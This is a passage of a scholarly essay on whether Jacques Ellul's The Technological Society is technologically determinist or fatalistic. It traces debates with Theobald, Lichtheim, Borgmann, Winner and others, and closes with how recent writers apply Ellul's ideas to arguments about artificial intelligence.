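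French readers were less receptive to Ellul's argument. Daniel Cérézuelle, a French student of Ellul's, told Mitcham that the French tended to blame social evils on the search for profit, and so looked to politics and the state for a cure. But Ellul had argued that ownership explained little and that the state was one of the main institutions spreading technique. He also felt that the Protestant establishment in Europe had never taken him seriously.

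Mitcham's explanation is plausible, but some of his evidence comes from recollections that Ellul's admirers sent him in 2011, which show why they read the book but not why most buyers did. As a rough comparison, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Japanese translations appeared between 1960 and 1975, mostly from less prominent publishers, and attracted little notice. This suggests that its backers helped the American edition considerably, but the comparison doesn't show how much the Center and the churches contributed and how much came from having Knopf as its publisher and Robert K. Merton's name on the jacket.

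## Whether Ellul was a determinist: the debate from 1964 to 2026

In the 1964 American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul gave two answers to whether people could do anything about technique. In the last chapter he wrote that it was vanity to think they could, but in the new foreword he urged them to try. Readers have argued ever since about which he meant, and they have often confused technological determinism with fatalism. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and fixes the shape of society, while *fatalism* is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. Someone who expects a river to flood a town is a determinist about the river, but he is a fatalist only if he also thinks that a dyke would make no difference.

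### The last chapter and the foreword

The book contains plenty of determinism. In a passage that Matlack quotes, Ellul called technique "the prime mover of all the rest", where "the rest" means all social, political and economic change. He began the last chapter with the sentence about vanity. He added that people had shut themselves inside an artificial world with "no exit", and that a new necessity was replacing the old one "with crushing finality".

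He was just as critical of people who hoped for a way out. Communists expected history to carry the technical society to freedom. The philosopher Henri Bergson and Ellul's former ally Mounier thought people could regain control through what Ellul called "an additional quantity of soul". He accused all of them of not understanding technique. Some technicians proposed to manage existing techniques with new machines, or to calculate human needs and make those the goal. Ellul replied that the new machines were only more technique, and that the calculation would leave out everything about people that nobody could measure.

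In the foreword, however, which he dated January 1964, Ellul called his forecast a probability that events might prove false. He named three things that could defeat it: a general war that destroyed the technical society, enough people recognizing the threat and asserting their freedom, or God's intervention. He thought that people achieve freedom by overcoming necessity, rather than simply possessing it, so they must first see what the necessity is. He described the book as "a call to the sleeper to awake".

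John Wilkinson, the translator, denied in his introduction that Ellul's position was technological determinism. He presented the book as the testimony of a Christian who thought that bearing witness to the technological society was more revolutionary than drawing up programmes of social action. Wilkinson also noted that if only a huge technical effort could turn technology aside, no one could be sure that the effort would not be one more technical scheme.

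The dates suggest that Ellul used the foreword to explain the book rather than to retreat from it. The "vanity" sentence may be only a few years older than the foreword, and he let both appear in the same volume. The French title, which refers to a stake still undecided, also suggests that he had never considered the matter closed.

The two texts are compatible if the last chapter describes what will happen while people stay asleep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 5 per cent chance of waking up, and that technique has a 10 per cent chance of taking over if they do and a 95 per cent chance if they don't. The overall chance of a takeover is then about 91 per cent. This forecast is very gloomy but not fatalistic, because waking up would cut the chance of a takeover from 95 to 10 per cent.

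However, the sentence about vanity contains no such condition, and a reader who skipped the foreword might well have missed it. Ellul also maintained in the foreword that an individual's acts and ideas "do not here and now exert any influence" on social mechanisms, so he rejected fatalism there but kept most of the determinism.

### Theobald and the question of who could act

The economist Robert Theobald reviewed the book in *The Nation* in October 1964, and he and Ellul continued the argument there the following May in *The Biology of Technique* (Ellul and Theobald, 1965). Theobald thought that technical development was driven by rivalry between countries and the race to keep demand level with production. Each country had to deter attackers and earn enough from exports to pay for its imports. He thought nobody could control technique for human benefit while these pressures lasted, but that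 a different economic system might make control possible.

Ellul answered that technique had broken free of such causes and now developed by "its own intrinsic laws". He predicted that economic reform, better relations between the powers and closer cooperation among nations would change practically nothing. The end of the Cold War tested part of this prediction. The arms race slowed but technical development did not, which favours Ellul. But commercial rivalry, which Theobald had also named as a cause, continued.

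Ellul conceded more in this exchange than he seems to have noticed. He allowed that forces outside technique give a technical society its "secondary characteristics". His example was the concentration camp, which he called an accidental result and expected to disappear. If outside forces can determine whether a society has concentration camps, they determine something its people would probably not consider secondary.

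Ellul also denied meaning to describe "any inexorable process". He had argued only that the outcome was becoming more likely because people did not grasp the problem. But when others said that "man" could still change course, he asked which people they meant. He thought intellectuals, technicians and politicians were too involved, philosophers and artists did not count because they were not technical people, and no individual's decision could alter the course of society. Only "a kind of psychological and spiritual revolution" in a large group would be enough, and he saw no sign that one had begun.

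This is close to the "quantity of soul" for which Ellul had mocked Bergson and Mounier. He could say that they wanted to keep the techniques and add some spirit, whereas he wanted people to first recognize that they were not free. But he had no better idea than they did of how such a change would start.

Theobald replied that a few wise and courageous people had always been the ones who changed societies, and that modern communications gave them more reach than ever. He found Ellul ambiguous and at times an extreme technological determinist, but noted that the same article ended with the hope of a "new freedom". His complaint is fair, because Ellul argued that each group was powerless, then relied on a movement that would have to begin among members of those groups.

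### The critics, from Lichtheim to Morozov

The charge of determinism has persisted. Elwell's *Technique and Control* reports that Google Scholar lists 98 citations of Ellul's book for 1989 and 321 for 2024. But Elwell warns that any of these could be a passing reference to technological determinism, which he calls "a standard charge of academics".

The historian George Lichtheim made a cruder complaint in the *New York Review of Books* in November 1964, that Ellul provided "no factual information". In an exchange of letters there the following March, Ellul replied that he had analysed 41 facts in the fourth chapter alone, quoted 198 modern authors and listed 275 books. Lichtheim answered that, in his considered opinion, the book was "a tissue of twaddle". Ellul's figures refute the claim that he offered no facts, but they do not show that the facts support his theory.

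Lichtheim mistook a single sentence about technical progress depending on bourgeois money for Ellul's whole explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Ellul corrected him, pointing out that he had analysed eight factors. His account of how technique began was therefore not determinist in any simple way, and the dispute is about his account of how it developed afterwards.

A more serious objection came from a sociology professor whom Matlack quotes without naming. This reviewer thought the thesis was unfalsifiable because it was largely true by definition. For example, if a school adopts standardized tests, Ellul can say that it has put measurable results first. If it adopts Maria Montessori's gentler methods instead, he can still count that as support, because he called progressive education a hidden tool for adapting children to society. The theory therefore cannot explain why a school chose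 one over the other.

Ellul said that events might prove him wrong, but he did not say which events, so this only partly answers the objection that his claims cannot be tested. Some of his narrower claims can be tested, including the one about better relations between the powers. The objection applies mainly to his general thesis that technique governs everything.

Christopher Lasch, an American historian, complained in 1970 of the book's "technological determinism" and its "bleakness". The philosopher Albert Borgmann went further in 1984, writing that Ellul tried to use technology "to explain everything" while leaving technology itself "entirely unexplained and obscure". Borgmann overstated the obscurity, because Ellul did define technique and describe its traits. But something present everywhere cannot explain differences between places, such as why one country with nuclear reactors builds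 bombs and another does not.

In 2013 Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, urged readers to give up talk of "'Technology' with a big T" altogether and ask how different technologies help or harm people. This is sensible advice for anyone drafting a law, but some problems arise from how techniques fit together.

An essay in The New Atlantis gives the 2020 lockdown as an example. American farmers dumped milk and destroyed crops while shops had empty shelves, because the country had two separate food chains, each supplying about half the market. The journalist Michael Pollan called it "economic efficiency gone mad". Someone studying milk tankers and supermarkets one at a time could easily have missed the danger. Ellul's approach makes the danger easier to see, but does not help an official decide which rule to change.

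### Exaggeration, theology and nonpower

Some of Ellul's defenders say he exaggerated on purpose. He wrote that jazz enslaves its listeners and that man "is caught like a fly in a bottle". Matlack thinks such claims, taken literally, are "rotten sociology". But Wilkinson said in an interview that Ellul reduced everything to absurdity for the sake of clarity. Katherine Temple argued in 1980 that Ellul described society as already machine-like only to show where it would probably end up if its present direction went unchecked. Ellul wanted people to ask whether they realized what their desires involved.

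This reading is a fairly good answer to Lasch's complaint about bleakness, and it is consistent with the foreword. Its weakness is that readers cannot tell which sentences Ellul meant literally. If he was exaggerating when he said that nobody can guide technique, he may also have been exaggerating when he called it autonomous. Yet he repeated the claim about autonomy in his reply to Theobald, where he was trying to clear up misunderstandings and had good reason to tone it down.

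The reading also depends on a guess about psychology. The New Atlantis essay takes Ellul to mean that people must feel the full grip of technique before they can find the freedom to act. Ellul told Theobald that people respond when they face radical danger, but merely wait if they think ready-made solutions exist. This may be true of some people, but others will give up when they hear that their situation is hopeless, and Ellul offered no evidence about which response is more common.

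Ellul complained that critics had read only half his work. In a 1970 article he said he answered every sociological study with a biblical or theological one, intending the two to stand in tension rather than the theology to refute the sociology. *The Meaning of the City* and *The Ethics of Freedom*, for example, are counterparts to *The Technological Society*. By 1981 he thought the attempt had failed, because nobody was reading the books together. *The future (and the now) according to Jacques Ellul* (2012) also draws on this pairing to argue that he was less deterministic and fatalistic than some critics claim.

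The pairing is good evidence that Ellul was not a fatalist, but weaker evidence that the book is not fatalistic. As Matlack points out, Ellul never mentioned in *The Technological Society* that it was one half of a pair. Readers who do not share his faith are also left with a full account of necessity but without the source from which he expected freedom to come.

In later essays Ellul came closer to a practical proposal. He called for an "ethics of nonpower", under which "man will agree not to do all he is capable of". People would choose not to make the fullest use of certain technical means, in private life and in public affairs. This answers the complaint that he had nothing to suggest. But it also requires people to choose a less efficient method, which they cannot do if automatism is strictly true.

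The difficulty comes from his own argument about competition. A household can give up its car without harming anyone else, but a country that gives up a weapon may lose to one that keeps it, so countries would have to hold back together. Ellul never made clear how this would happen. In 1974, biologists together halted certain genetic experiments for a few months, but they were a small profession whose members could easily reach one another.

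### From technological society to technological system

In his 1977 sequel, *The Technological System*, Ellul returned to the question of autonomy. He wrote that the stage of the "technological society", which he had identified 25 years earlier, was over and that technology had become a system. He took an example from Georges Seurat's 1976 study of factories. In an old factory, groups of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so a breakdown in one group did not affect the others. In a new one, a single large machine performed each stage, material flowed continuously from one machine to the next, and computers carried information to a central control room.

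The example gives a more exact meaning to the claim that all techniques form one whole, namely that each part depends on the others working. But it also shows how people could intervene. Ellul observed that such a factory needs trained, responsible workers who will not strike or commit sabotage, because either would do immense damage. He treated this as a demand the system places on people. This dependence also gives a few workers the power to stop production, which they lacked when stocks could cover a breakdown.

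In 1977 Ellul kept most of the traits but rearranged them. He put autonomy first, whereas in the earlier book it had come last, after the traits that supported it. He moved automatism and self-augmentation to a separate part on technical progress and added a chapter on the absence of finality, the idea that technique advances from what is already possible and not towards a chosen goal. He also distinguished the technological system from the society that contains it, which narrows the thesis by leaving parts of social life outside the system. Elwell finds "few new insights" in the sequel, which seems harsh given this change.

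Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, treat autonomy and determinism as separate theses of Ellul's. The distinction helps because autonomy concerns what steers technique, while determinism concerns its effects on society. A person could agree that nobody steers technique and still expect different societies to live with it in different ways. Ellul himself admitted that rigorous planning and good public transport had made Stockholm agreeable, though he detected some anxiety there about what would come next.

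Langdon Winner took the idea in a more political direction in *Autonomous Technology*, which also appeared in 1977. He kept Ellul's point that people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, and called it "reverse adaptation". For instance, an electricity company that has built large power stations has a reason to persuade its customers to use more electricity. But Winner put more emphasis on how large systems drift when their makers neglect the consequences. He argued that the trouble in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* starts when Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature. On this account, people have lost control partly through neglect, so they may be able to recover some of it. Winner suggested deliberately dismantling some systems to learn how much people depend on them.

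### Ellul in arguments about artificial intelligence

Ellul briefly discussed "thinking machines" in the last chapter of *The Technological Society*. He counted them among the new instruments that were supposed to help people master their technical surroundings, and dismissed them as techniques "of the second degree". According to a *Chronicles* review of his late book *The Technological Bluff* (English translation, 1990), he later hoped computers might give people some control, but came to think they only served the technical system.

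Recent writers have applied Ellul's work to artificial intelligence. In *Jacques Ellul : technologie ou liberté ?*, Benjamin Caraco (2026) reviewed two new French volumes edited by the political scientist Patrick Chastenet, a friend of Ellul's. One collects papers from a 2024 conference in Bordeaux. The other reprints four of Ellul's books, including *The Technological System* and a work of theology, because Ellul wanted people to read his theology alongside his work on technology. Caraco thinks AI fits Ellul's definition of the technical phenomenon perfectly. But he reads the work as a call to be clear-sighted about technologies that others present as inevitable, and observes that even in the United States AI now arouses more fear and protest than hope. Chastenet likewise draws on Ellul to argue that people should stop treating AI as sacred.

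Both men therefore use Ellul against the claim that AI is inevitable, a reading that fits the foreword much better than the last chapter. Caraco also recognizes that Ellul's work lends itself more to individual than to collective action. This limit matters for AI because one person can decline to use a chatbot but has almost no say in whether an employer, a bank or an army adopts similar systems.

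Elwell is gloomier and expects general artificial intelligence to give large organizations more power and control, because they develop such techniques for their own purposes and are best placed to exploit them. A prediction about who will benefit does not imply that nobody can stop the technology, and Elwell asks in the same preface whether any forces could counter the growth of organizational power.

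Ellul's claim that nobody can stop technique applies to technique as a whole, not to each technique, which limits its use as evidence that nobody can stop AI. A government could ban a face-recognition system or an automated weapon without contradicting anything in the book. It is harder to separate AI in general from Ellul's claim, because firms, courts, schools and armies can all adopt the same methods, which brings AI closer to what he meant by the whole. He would expect a banned system to return under another name or in another country, so supporters of a ban would have to explain how they meant to prevent that.
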